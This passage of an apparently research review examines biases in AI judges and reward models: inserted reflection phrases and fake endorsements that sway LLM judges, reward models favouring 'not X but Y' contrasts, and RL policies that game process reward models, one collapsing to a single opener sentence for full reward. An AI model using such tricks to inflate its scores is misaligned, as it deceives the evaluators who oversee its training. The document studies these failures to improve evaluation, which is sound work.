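Wang, Lou and colleagues tested the phrase with the answers in both orders, and the shift towards the later answer is evidence against mere randomness, at least for DeepSeek models. Neither paper includes a test with neutral text between the answers, so the results don't show whether the phrase gets credit for suggesting thought or whether any interruption would have the same effect.

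The closest test to one with a neutral text is a distraction test in the earlier paper. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence about one of the answers, such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend". On Emerton, average accuracy fell from 75% to 57% when the sentence was about the right answer and rose to 84% when it was about the wrong one. The sentence isn't a proper control because it names an answer and, in the published example, comes before both. But it contains no sign of thought, and it shifted verdicts more than the short phrases did in THEATER.

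The tests also differ from training, where a policy writes only its own answer. The policy could open that answer with "wait, let me think", and a judge that saw it second would read nearly the same text as in THEATER. But the judge might also see the answer first, an arrangement neither paper tried. A later section covers careful-sounding rewrites of the reasoning within an agent's own response.

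### Endorsement and reflection

The longer insertions in THEATER come in three kinds, all written by Claude 3.5 to support the wrong answer.

- A bare endorsement is one sentence that appeals to authority or popularity, such as "Many experts agree that" the wrong answer is right. The instructions ruled out any reference to evidence.
- A multi-step analysis uses two to four short sentences that sound thoughtful and reach the wrong conclusion.
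- A fake reflection starts from a first intuition, which may be correct, then announces a reconsideration, weighs the options and settles on the wrong answer.

The bare endorsement shows the least thinking, but it did the most harm on preference questions. Reasoning models kept 42% of their verdicts after an endorsement and 61% after a fake reflection. The next table gives accuracy on Truthy and Chemistry.

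| Inserted text | Ordinary models, Truthy | Reasoning models, Truthy | GPT-5, Truthy | Ordinary models, Chemistry | Reasoning models, Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare endorsement | 49% | 44% | 61% | 42% | 55% |
| Multi-step analysis | 60% | 60% | 80% | 43% | 59% |
| Fake reflection | 56% | 53% | 70% | 39% | 58% |

On Truthy, the fake reflection did less damage than the endorsement but more than the multi-step analysis, even though it contains the most reasoning markers. If judges gave more credit for more display, it should have done the most damage. Wang, Fan and colleagues write that endorsements were the most harmful on factual questions as well. On Chemistry, however, the three texts did similar damage, and ordinary models did slightly worse after a fake reflection.

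A simpler explanation for the preference results is that judges defer to reported opinion. In these datasets the "better" answer is the one that people preferred, so a claim about what experts or most people think would be relevant if it were true. Wang, Lou and colleagues had already tried supporting wrong answers with a sentence that contained no reasoning, "90% of people believe option A is better". Average accuracy fell from 73% to 35% on Emerton, but only from 73% to 71% on history questions, where popularity is weaker evidence.

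The same researchers also attached invented academic sources to wrong answers. On Emerton, average accuracy rose from 66% to 74%, so the invented sources didn't help the wrong answers there. On factual questions, false authority lowered average accuracy by 11 to 17 points, but in the published example from those sets, a Harvard professor states which answer is correct. Judges seem to respond more to being told which answer is correct than to an answer that looks well supported.

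A fake reflection also includes material that weakens it. One example includes a concession that a blue sky "is commonly seen every day" before its argument that the sky is green, and it ends with only the claim that this "could actually be right". Wang, Fan and colleagues suggest that elaborate arguments give a judge more inconsistencies to find. The inserted texts differ in length, confidence and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflective wording. A cleaner test would use the same endorsement twice and add "at first I thought otherwise" to one copy. Averages might also hide opposite reactions. Tu, Ni and Bi found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that weaker and stronger judges respond differently when they see the reasoning behind an answer.

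### What the judges wrote

Wang, Fan and colleagues compared chains of thought with and without the insertions to see how the insertions work. They published six pairs, one for each kind of insertion, from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B, and marked the expressions of doubt and confidence in them. They concluded that short phrases make a judge reason more simply and with less doubt.

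The examples of short phrases give this little support. With "wait", DeepSeek-R1 wrote 253 words instead of 291 and dropped its two expressions of doubt, but still reached the right answer. With "Let me think", QwQ-32B wrote 280 words instead of 223 and was right both times, though the order of the two answers also differed between its runs. With "However, on second thought", DeepSeek-R1 chose the first answer, the opposite of what superficial reflection bias predicts.

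The influence of the endorsements was easier to see in the model's written reasoning. After reading that many experts preferred answer A, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it still needed to reason for itself, but ended by guessing why experts would like A. In a similar example from Wang, Lou and colleagues, which used the majority claim, the model first found the two answers equally accurate, then wrote "I notice 90% preferred Answer A, suggesting I'm missing something" and changed its criteria until A came out ahead. Both examples are consistent with the model deferring to others' opinions, but each is a single case, and a written chain of thought may not match the process that produced the verdict.

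### Warnings and self-reflection

Wang, Fan and colleagues tried two instructions as remedies. One tells the judge to check the logic and not to be swayed by "elaborate but empty reasoning". The other asks it to reflect on whether superficial features are influencing it and whether it is taking shortcuts. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, as a range over the three insertions of each type.

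| Models and insertion | Warning, Truthy | Self-reflection, Truthy | Warning, Chemistry | Self-reflection, Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short phrases | 0 to +5 | −4 to +2 | 0 to +8 | −2 to +1 |
| Reasoning, short phrases | −5 to +1 | −8 to −1 | +4 to +9 | +4 to +10 |
| Ordinary, longer texts | −12 to 0 | −3 to +1 | +5 to +9 | −1 to +4 |
| Reasoning, longer texts | +1 to +4 | −1 to +3 | +4 to +6 | +2 to +5 |

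An earlier version of the paper, *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*, reports that the warning helped by up to 12% on factual questions and 1% to 3% on preference questions. That summary omits the losses, the largest of which was among ordinary models, which did 12 points worse against fake reflections when warned. The eight-point loss under self-reflection comes from o1-mini alone, which fell from 99% to 20%. Because the right answer was always first, o1-mini may have switched from nearly always choosing the first answer to mostly choosing the second.

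The gains on Chemistry may not come from resisting the phrase either. Reasoning models scored about 76% with neither the phrase nor the warning, 77% with "wait" between the answers, and 86% with both. The warning therefore did more than cancel the phrase, and may have made the judges more careful about chemistry. Almost half of the nine-point gain came from one model, the 70B relative of DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 45% to 87%. Giving the same warning on questions without a phrase would show how much of the gain is general.

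In the earlier paper, Wang, Lou and colleagues had more success against the majority claim. On Truthy, a warning raised average accuracy by 19 points, self-reflection by 10, and examples of unbiased judging by 27. Against ordinary position bias, the warning and self-reflection changed average accuracy by between −2 and +4 points. The researchers didn't try any remedy on the "let me think" phrase, but if the phrase works mainly through position, the weak results on Truthy in THEATER are unsurprising. The wording of the warning could also matter, since the earlier warnings targeted the specific biases under test, while the one in THEATER cautions against elaborate reasoning and doesn't mention appeals to experts or popular opinion. The THEATER warning raised accuracy against bare endorsements on Truthy by three points for reasoning models and not at all for ordinary ones.

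## Distinctions of the form "not X but Y"

The phrase "the trigger, not the cause" makes a claim, unlike "Thought process:" or "let me think", so a careful grader can check whether it is true and whether the answer needed it. No published experiment appears to have tested how evaluators score this phrase or any other contrast between a trigger and a cause. The closest evidence comes from two October 2026 studies, one of "rather than" in English research papers and the other of a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y".

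Orators used such corrections long before language models did. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, traces them to a rhetorical figure, called epanorthosis in Greek and *correctio* in Latin, in which a speaker strengthens, softens or replaces an earlier statement. Cicero complained that the conspirator Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself to say that Catiline was even coming to the Senate. The Roman teacher Quintilian thought that pretending to reconsider made a speech seem unprepared, and so made the speaker seem less calculating to the judge.

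### How often models use it

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) compares 4,744 papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with language models, with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words. The form "X, not Y", as in "the trigger, not the cause", rose from 0.049 to 0.201, while the plainer "instead of" became less common. The researchers also had language models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For the 2019 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words and the older GPT-4o used it 0.08 times, compared with 0.11 in the originals.

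Other genres show a less consistent pattern. Boggia compared how often three Claude models and human writers used corrective constructions. The models used more in speeches (33.5 against 14.9 per 10,000 words) and fewer in informal answers to questions (1.3 against 8.2), with no clear difference in argumentative essays. Neither gap would stay significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts from four language models with 150 by human writers. The models used performed expressions of hesitancy twice as often as the human writers, and rhetorical questions less than half as often.

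Frequency alone also can't show that a phrase is empty. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need" and points out that explicit transitions and repeated technical terms can serve a purpose. For formulaic contrasts, it proposes asking whether the structure advances the argument or only adds emphasis.

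### Reward models and the extra clause

To test whether reward models favour the construction, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences with a "rather than" clause from research papers and made two more versions of each. They deleted the clause in the first version, and in the second they had Claude Opus 5.5 replace it with a clause that drew no contrast and was within a word of the same length. In an invented example, "we trained a small model rather than a large one" would become "we trained a small model" in the first version and "we trained a small model in all of our experiments" in the second.

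The researchers gave each reward model the preceding sentence of the paper, asked for the next one, and submitted each version as the answer. The four reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and were built on open language models of different sizes.

| Reward model | Gain from the "rather than" clause | Gain from a neutral clause | Difference | Sentences in which "rather than" scored higher than the neutral clause |
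|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 70% |

All four models preferred the sentence with the "rather than" clause to the sentence without it. A neutral clause produced 54% to 70% of the same gain, so more than half of the preference is for extra text. Without the neutral version, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the contrast. The remaining gaps of 0.26 to 1.13 are still large enough to matter in training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they give the "rather than" version a 56% to 76% chance of being preferred to the neutral one.

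A clause might also raise a sentence's score by making it sound more positive. GPT-6-sol rated the sentiment of every version from −2 to +2, and the originals were slightly less positive on average (+0.02) than the shortened sentences (+0.07) and those with a neutral clause (+0.13). In a regression that controlled for sentiment, all four reward models still significantly preferred the original to the neutral version.

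Zamaraeva and colleagues name two limits. All four reward models come from one family and may share a bias that others lack. Each sentence had only one replacement clause, so the test can't separate credit for the contrast from credit for what the clause mentions. From "rather than a large one", the reader learns which alternative the writer passed over, and a reward model could reasonably give a higher score for that information. The effect was also less consistent in the 90 sentences from 2019, where only two of the four models clearly scored the original above the neutral version, though a small effect is harder to detect in a sample of that size.

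Two of the researchers labelled uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. In three of the four reward models, the clause raised the score more in the 2026 sentences that the first researcher found annoying than in those the same researcher found legitimate, with clause length held constant. The second researcher's labels showed no such difference.

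### How preference data comes to reward a phrase

A reward model learns from choices between responses, so a slight preference among raters is enough to give a phrase a higher score. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured such a preference for single words. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with the version given instruction and preference training, and listed the words that the latter used more, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They then had the latter write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords and chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract that contained many of the listed words and one that contained few.

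The participants came from English-speaking countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. In 4,039 choices, they preferred the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. The abstracts in each pair were separate texts and could differ in other ways, so the words may not account for the whole preference. A preference this small would be hard to notice in any one rater's choices, but training combines the choices of many raters.

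Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for a similar preference for contrasts in four public preference datasets. Their regression related the rater's choice in each pair of responses to the presence of a contrast form, and controlled for the difference in length because raters tend to choose longer responses. An odds ratio above 1 means that raters chose responses with the form more often than length alone would predict.

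| Form | HelpSteer3 (rated by people) | HelpSteer2 (rated by people) | Tülu 3 (rated by GPT-4o) | UltraFeedback (rated by GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.13 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| "instead of" | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

An odds ratio of 1.24 means that if two responses are equally long and only one contains "rather than", that one wins about 55% of the time. Human raters favoured "rather than" more than the GPT models did. For "X, not Y", the form of the 1914 phrase, the ratio was above 1 in three collections and below 1 in the Tülu 3 data.

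These regressions control only for length. Responses that draw contrasts may also be more precise or better argued, and raters may have preferred them for that reason. The test with edited sentences rules out this explanation, because the rest of each sentence stays the same, but it covers only "rather than".

Comparisons between two responses also miss the effect of repetition. The two annotators found 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying, and they rarely agreed on which ones. But half of the 2026 papers contain at least six uses. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying the first annotator, independently of the others, a paper with six uses has a 52% chance of annoying that annotator at least once. A rater who compares two short responses may see the construction only once and take it as a sign of care. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that training on such comparisons rewards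 the single use and can't account for how the construction reads across a whole paper.

### Asking a model to be honest

Some preference data includes ratings for honesty, and a sentence that rejects a cruder claim can look honest. Researchers can test part of this idea with UltraFeedback, which contains 256,000 responses, each generated with an instruction to be helpful, honest, truthful or harmless, or to state a confidence level. The instructions were assigned at random, so a difference in wording between the groups is an effect of the instruction.

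Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds that a response contained "rather than" by 15%, "instead of" by 13% and "not X but Y" by 34%. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y", which amplifies a claim, by 32%. The shift in "rather than" is small, since a rate of 10% under the helpfulness instruction would become about 11% under the honesty instruction. Asking for an explicit confidence level did not raise the odds of any of these forms.

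A general request for honesty therefore made the models add corrections and disclaimers more often. The experiment did not test whether graders reward these additions or whether training for honesty has the same effect, and all the models date from 2023.

The research papers display similar caution when they use "rather than" to decline a stronger claim about their own work, as some do in phrases like "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two language models classified a sample of uses of "rather than". They agreed that a use was this kind of disclaimer in none of the 40 from 2019, 11% of those from 2026, and 28% of those that GPT-5.6-sol wrote. These disclaimers annoyed both annotators more often than other uses did. A later section covers how judges respond when a paper makes its claims stronger or weaker.

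### Corrections that the context did not call for

The English study didn't test whether reward models give more credit to a contrast when it is useful. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, "not X, but Y". Five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese prompts and used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing, although the human writers had answered different prompts.

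The researchers sorted individual uses with a decision tree. They first set aside defective uses, such as a correction that is false or that attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it. They then asked three questions about the rest.

1. Does the sentence reject one thing and put another in its place?
2. Does the context give a reason to reject X, apart from the sentence itself?
3. Does the correction add anything that the answer hasn't already established?

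A use is substantive if all three answers are yes, and optional otherwise. In the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", the correction is substantive if the user has just reported that a faster processor didn't help. It is optional if nothing in the conversation pointed to the processor, or if the response has already ruled it out.

Of 307 uses by the commercial models, 141 were substantive, 162 (52.8%) were optional and only 4 were defective. Nearly all the optional uses failed the second question (74) or the third (86). In a sample of 33 human uses, a third were optional. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model-written uses, and people reviewed the labels. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 cases and agreed on 77, so the line between needed and unneeded corrections is partly a matter of judgement. Nobody reviewed the automatic labels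 for the human uses in the same way.

To test evaluators, Peng and colleagues changed "not X but Y" in the answers to "Y, not X" in one version and kept only Y in another. Five reward models scored the original and both edited versions. For optional uses of "not X but Y", FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias scored the original order higher than the reordered one in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. ArmoRM favored the original order less strongly, and InternLM2 favored the reordered version.

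Another language model had rated the general quality of each version. Where the two orders received equal ratings on every dimension, the first three reward models scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of untied comparisons, and InternLM2 did so in 36%. "The trigger, not the cause" follows the order that the three models usually scored lower. If this pattern carries over from Mandarin to English, they would score "not the cause, but the trigger" higher.

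Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, also compared the original with each edited version, once in each order. A score of 0.5 means a tie, and 0.75 means a weak preference for the original. Claude's average scores were as follows.

| Correction | Original against Y alone | Original against "Y, not X" |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 0.632 | 0.567 |
| No reason for it in the context | 0.630 | 0.563 |
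| Already established in the answer | 0.638 | 0.565 |

Claude favoured the construction about equally whether or not the context called for it. GPT-6.1-sol had a much weaker preference, at 0.519 and 0.517 for corrections with no reason in the context. For both judges, the scores for needed and unneeded corrections differed by at most 0.005, and every 95% interval for the difference included zero. The judges' instructions listed relevance and concision among the criteria, so an unneeded correction should have lowered the answer's score.

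Claude met neither of the two conditions for a sound evaluator. Its verdicts changed with word order, which should make little difference, and stayed the same when the usefulness of the correction changed. Claude had also produced the labels, so it could sort the corrections, at least well enough to pass review, when the decision tree directed it to the context. It didn't apply that distinction when it graded whole answers.

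Labeling errors would shrink a real difference, but they are unlikely to reduce a large one to almost nothing. For Claude, the published intervals are consistent with a difference of about 0.03 in either direction, compared with an overall preference of 0.13 above a tie.

The preference for the original over Y alone may include some credit for length, because Peng and colleagues had no neutral clause to replace the rejected X. The reordered version keeps both X and Y, so length can't explain the smaller preference for the original order. Together, the five reward models slightly favoured needed corrections over optional ones when the alternative was Y alone, but showed no clear difference when it was the reordered version.

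A judge can notice the fault and discount it. In one published example, a commentary said that Lionel Messi had won his World Cup title "not because he finally won" but because more than twenty years of effort had brought him redemption. Nobody had claimed that the title was only about winning, and a team does win the title by winning the final. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it to the reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

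### Where the habit comes from

The two October studies reached different results about where in training the habit originates. Both tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

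Peng and colleagues compared successive versions of five open model families on the Chinese prompts. The construction became more frequent at all seven steps they could measure, five from the base model to supervised fine-tuning and two from supervised fine-tuning to DPO. For Tülu 3, the DPO step added 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters, or about one every 65,000 characters.

Zamaraeva and colleagues had the three Tülu 3 versions write English research papers and found no rise in the use of "rather than". For papers based on 2026 abstracts, the rate was 0.44 per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 in the final version. For papers based on 2019 abstracts, the rate stayed between 0.04 and 0.09.

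Both results are fragile. The first drafts in the English test contained only 21 to 26 uses per stage. In the Mandarin test, excluding answers that reached the length limit reverses the change at the first step for one family, OLMo 2, and in another family much of the density comes from repetition within answers. The studies also differ in language, construction and task. Zamaraeva and colleagues did not test the base model, so they could not have seen a rise during supervised fine-tuning. The studies therefore directly conflict only on the DPO step.

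Tülu 3 used the Mandarin "not X but Y" construction more after DPO, but its preference data shows no clear preference for it. In 271,958 pairs, the construction appeared in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers. After Peng and colleagues controlled for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.33. The increase may have accompanied a broader change in style, or it may have been due to chance.

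The studies agree that these open models use the constructions much less than recent commercial ones. The open checkpoints used the Mandarin construction 0 to 1.41 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts and 2.38 to 8.68 in the commercial models. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that commercial developers' preference data and training objectives cause the difference. Those developers don't publish enough detail to test this, and their models also differ from Tülu 3 in size and age.

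Boggia also thinks preference training is the most likely main cause, extrapolating from research on single words. One of Boggia's own experiments complicates this explanation. In 570 pairs of Italian texts, the preferred version was always the plainer one. A model trained on these pairs with DPO learned to rank them correctly, but on new prompts its use of the construction rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on plain versions alone cut it from 75.4 to 1.7. These were small pilots without significance tests, but they suggest that a preference in the data doesn't always move a policy's wording in the same direction. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on pairs that differ only in the construction. A later section covers training on such pairs.

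### A four-version test

Neither study swapped X and Y. Peng and colleagues changed the word order but kept the meaning, and Zamaraeva and colleagues removed the contrast. A swap keeps the form but makes the claim false, so it directly tests whether an evaluator's score depends on what the distinction claims or only on its form. For the 1914 question, four versions of the opening sentence would be enough, with the rest of the answer unchanged.

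- Correct: "The assassination in Sarajevo was the trigger, not the cause."
- Swapped: "The assassination in Sarajevo was the cause, not the trigger."
- Deleted: the answer starts with its second sentence.
- Neutral: "The assassination in Sarajevo took place on a Sunday morning."

The correct, swapped and neutral sentences have the same number of words, and the correct and swapped ones use the same words. The table uses invented scores out of 10 to illustrate how each kind of evaluator would score the argued answer.

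| Evaluator | Correct | Swapped | Deleted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the distinction | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Pays for the form | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Pays for length | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

All three give the correct version an 8, so that score alone is uninformative, and a one-point gain over the neutral version could be fair credit for a true claim. The swapped version is more informative because it contradicts the argument that follows, so an evaluator that takes the distinction's meaning into account should score it below the neutral version. If the swapped version scores above the neutral version, the form raised the score more than the false claim lowered it, and a policy could gain reward by writing false distinctions.

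Real evaluators may mix these patterns. Scores of 8 for the correct version, 7.5 for the swapped one and 7 for the neutral one would mean the evaluator gives some credit for the form and some for getting the distinction right. Scores also vary from run to run, so the test would need many questions and several gradings of each version.

The same four openings can go before the bare answer, which offers no argument. If the correct version outscores the neutral version by as much there as it does with the argued answer, the evaluator gives credit for the distinction whether or not anything supports it.

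Changing the question would reproduce the test by Peng and colleagues. If a user asks "Why did war break out in 1914?", there is a reason to make the correction, since many people would name the assassination. A user who asks "I know the assassination was only the trigger, so what made war likely?" has already made the distinction. A judge that reads the context should give less credit for opening with the same accurate correction after the second question.

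An evaluator could still pass the swap test by recognising a familiar formula. Textbooks often describe the assassination as a trigger, so an evaluator could mark down the swapped sentence without assessing the argument. The test should therefore include questions for which the less familiar order is right. If the question is why a man went blind after drinking methanol, the true sentence is "the methanol was the cause, not the trigger", and an evaluator that has learned only the usual formula would score the false version higher.

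## Step-by-step reward models in mathematics

A step in a mathematical solution usually either follows from the earlier steps or doesn't, so a process reward model (PRM), which scores every step, should be able to distinguish reasoning from text that only announces it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs from two developers, first by editing finished solutions and measuring how the scores changed, then by training policies on the scores alone. Rewording a finished solution barely changed its score, but one of the trained policies wrote elaborate wrong solutions and the other wrote only a single opening sentence.

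### One reward from many step scores

The two PRMs, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, give each step a score between 0 and 1. Skywork's score estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, while Qwen's estimates whether the step is correct. Tiwari and colleagues therefore used the last step's score as the reward with Skywork and the lowest step score with Qwen.

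Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built the Qwen model, explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* why the rules for combining step scores differ. An estimate of eventual success reflects all the steps so far, so the estimate after the last step covers the whole solution. A correctness score covers only one step, and one bad step can ruin a solution. When they used PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, the last score worked better for PRMs trained on estimates of success, and the lowest score or the product of the scores worked better for those trained on correctness labels.

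The table uses invented scores for two responses to a hard problem.

| Response | Estimates of success | Reward (last) | Correctness scores | Reward (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, with a mistake in the third and a confident ending | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.05 |
| An opening sentence and nothing else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the reward is the last step's score, a convincing ending can make up for an earlier mistake. Using the lowest step score prevents this, but each added step can then only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so the safest response is a short one that makes no mathematical claim. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Stop Summation* that PRMs of this kind score a step from only the question and the preceding text, so a first step gets the same score whether a full solution follows it or nothing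 does.

Qwen is better than Skywork at finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Qwen scored 73.5 out of 100, compared with 42.1 for Skywork 7B and 36.4 for Skywork 1.5B. Among solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, Qwen found the mistake in 54% and Skywork 7B in 28%. Skywork 7B also gave its lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that its scores depend more on the answer than on the reasoning.

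### Edits to finished solutions

Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit either the solution or the question in ProcessBench problems in eight ways. GPT-4o also checked that each edit had kept or changed the meaning as intended, and the researchers reviewed pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score for Qwen and the 7B Skywork model.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
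|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits keep the meaning, and none of them changed the average score by more than 0.04. Of these, the wordier versions come closest to testing the effect of reasoning markers. In one example, "Divide both sides by 4 to isolate x" became a long sentence that begins "Now, in order to solve for the variable x". This padding slightly lowered the average score. However, none of the edits specifically added a pause or a self-check.

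Qwen's scores fell sharply after edits that changed the meaning by altering numbers or inventing assumptions, while Skywork's fell much less. The scoring rules may account for part of this gap. In the published example of an invented assumption, GPT-4o added "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step. One bad step is enough to bring down the lowest score, but the estimated chance of success should hardly change if the later steps still lead to the right answer. Skywork's small drop may therefore be accurate as a forecast of the answer, even though it is a poor measure of the reasoning.

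Qwen's average also doesn't show that many scores fell by about 1 after an invented assumption while others barely changed. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, an average change of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the invented assumptions left the score unchanged.

The results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen largely misses it. But the average drop was larger for Qwen than for Skywork. Skywork's changes averaged −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The text and the averages can't both be right about Skywork. This discrepancy matters because Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with complementary strengths. By the averages, Qwen responded more strongly to three of the four edits that change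 the meaning or context, and Skywork responded more strongly to the fourth, a missing question.

### What happens without the question

If a PRM's score hardly changes when the question is removed, the PRM may be grading the solution as a piece of text. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had tested this a year earlier with two Skywork PRMs and two graders built on Llama 3.1, one of which was a PRM. They sampled 32 solutions to each question and compared the scores for the complete input and an altered one. In some versions, they removed the question, replaced it with another or changed its numbers. In others, they cut the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

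Removing the question changed the smaller Skywork model's scores the least. Substituting another question had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one, especially on grade-school problems. Of the cuts to the solution, the one that left only the final answer changed the scores the most.

The graders then chose the best of several solutions from altered inputs. The next table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over four benchmarks. A strong 7B policy wrote the solutions for Skywork, and a weak 1B policy wrote those for the Llama PRM.

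| Input to the PRM | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Complete | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Unrelated question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

The Skywork figures are close together because selection could add only about two points to such a strong policy. The Llama figures are more informative. Selection added 8.2 points with the complete input and 6.3 without the question, so about three quarters of the benefit remained. The benefit disappeared with an unrelated question.

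Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem, but their results support a weaker claim. A solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so removing the question leaves much of its information in place. All the candidates were also written for the right question, so a PRM could choose well just by spotting mistakes. The Llama PRM chose badly when given an unrelated question, so its scores do depend on the question when there is one. Cutting the second half of a solution removes the answer, so a change in the estimated chance of success doesn't indicate a fault either.

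The evidence shows that these PRMs respond to whether the parts of a text fit together. This does little to prevent an opener such as "let's solve this problem step by step" from earning credit, because it fits any question.

### Two training runs

Tiwari and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using the PRM's score as the only reward.

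With the 1.5B Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy responded to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Training with a judge that had the reference answers led to a similar collapse into openers, but the cause was different. That judge wrongly marked openers as correct answers. The Qwen PRM may have scored the sentence correctly as a step, since it contains no mathematical mistake. The error was treating the lowest step score as a grade for the whole response.

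The opener itself may not have raised the score. In training runs by Cheng and colleagues, another PRM gave high scores to empty responses and to "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday," which, like the opener, contain no mathematical mistakes. The policy trained against the Qwen PRM may have converged on an opener because it already wrote such sentences often. Scoring a blank line and "Thank you." with the same PRM would show whether the opener scores any higher.

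A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly solve AIME problems to begin with, so even a perfect check of the final answer would have found few right answers to reward. The Skywork run shows that reward can rise eightfold without any matching improvement in accuracy, but not that the PRM made the policy worse at mathematics.

### Where the 43% figure comes from

Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the reward gained in the Skywork run to style. They based this figure on three sets of solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which the policy had not trained on. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. After rewording meant to preserve the mathematics, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472.

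total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

loss from rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share attributed to style = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

A better argument should keep its score when reworded, so any score lost in the rewording is attributed to the original wording. This holds only if the rewording left the content intact. The trained policy's solutions were long and flawed, which makes them harder to reword faithfully than ordinary solutions. The 43% is too high if the rewording dropped a step or garbled an equation, and may be too low if it repaired a mistake. The paper describes checks for the edited benchmark solutions but reports no separate check for these reworded ones.

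The comparison also lacks a control in which the untrained policy's solutions are reworded. If rewording alone had lowered their average from 0.246 to 0.200, subtracting that 0.046 from the loss would leave 0.123, or 31% of the gain. The closest available figure is an average drop of 0.02 for rephrased benchmark solutions. Subtracting it instead would leave 38% of the gain, but it comes from the larger Skywork model and different text.

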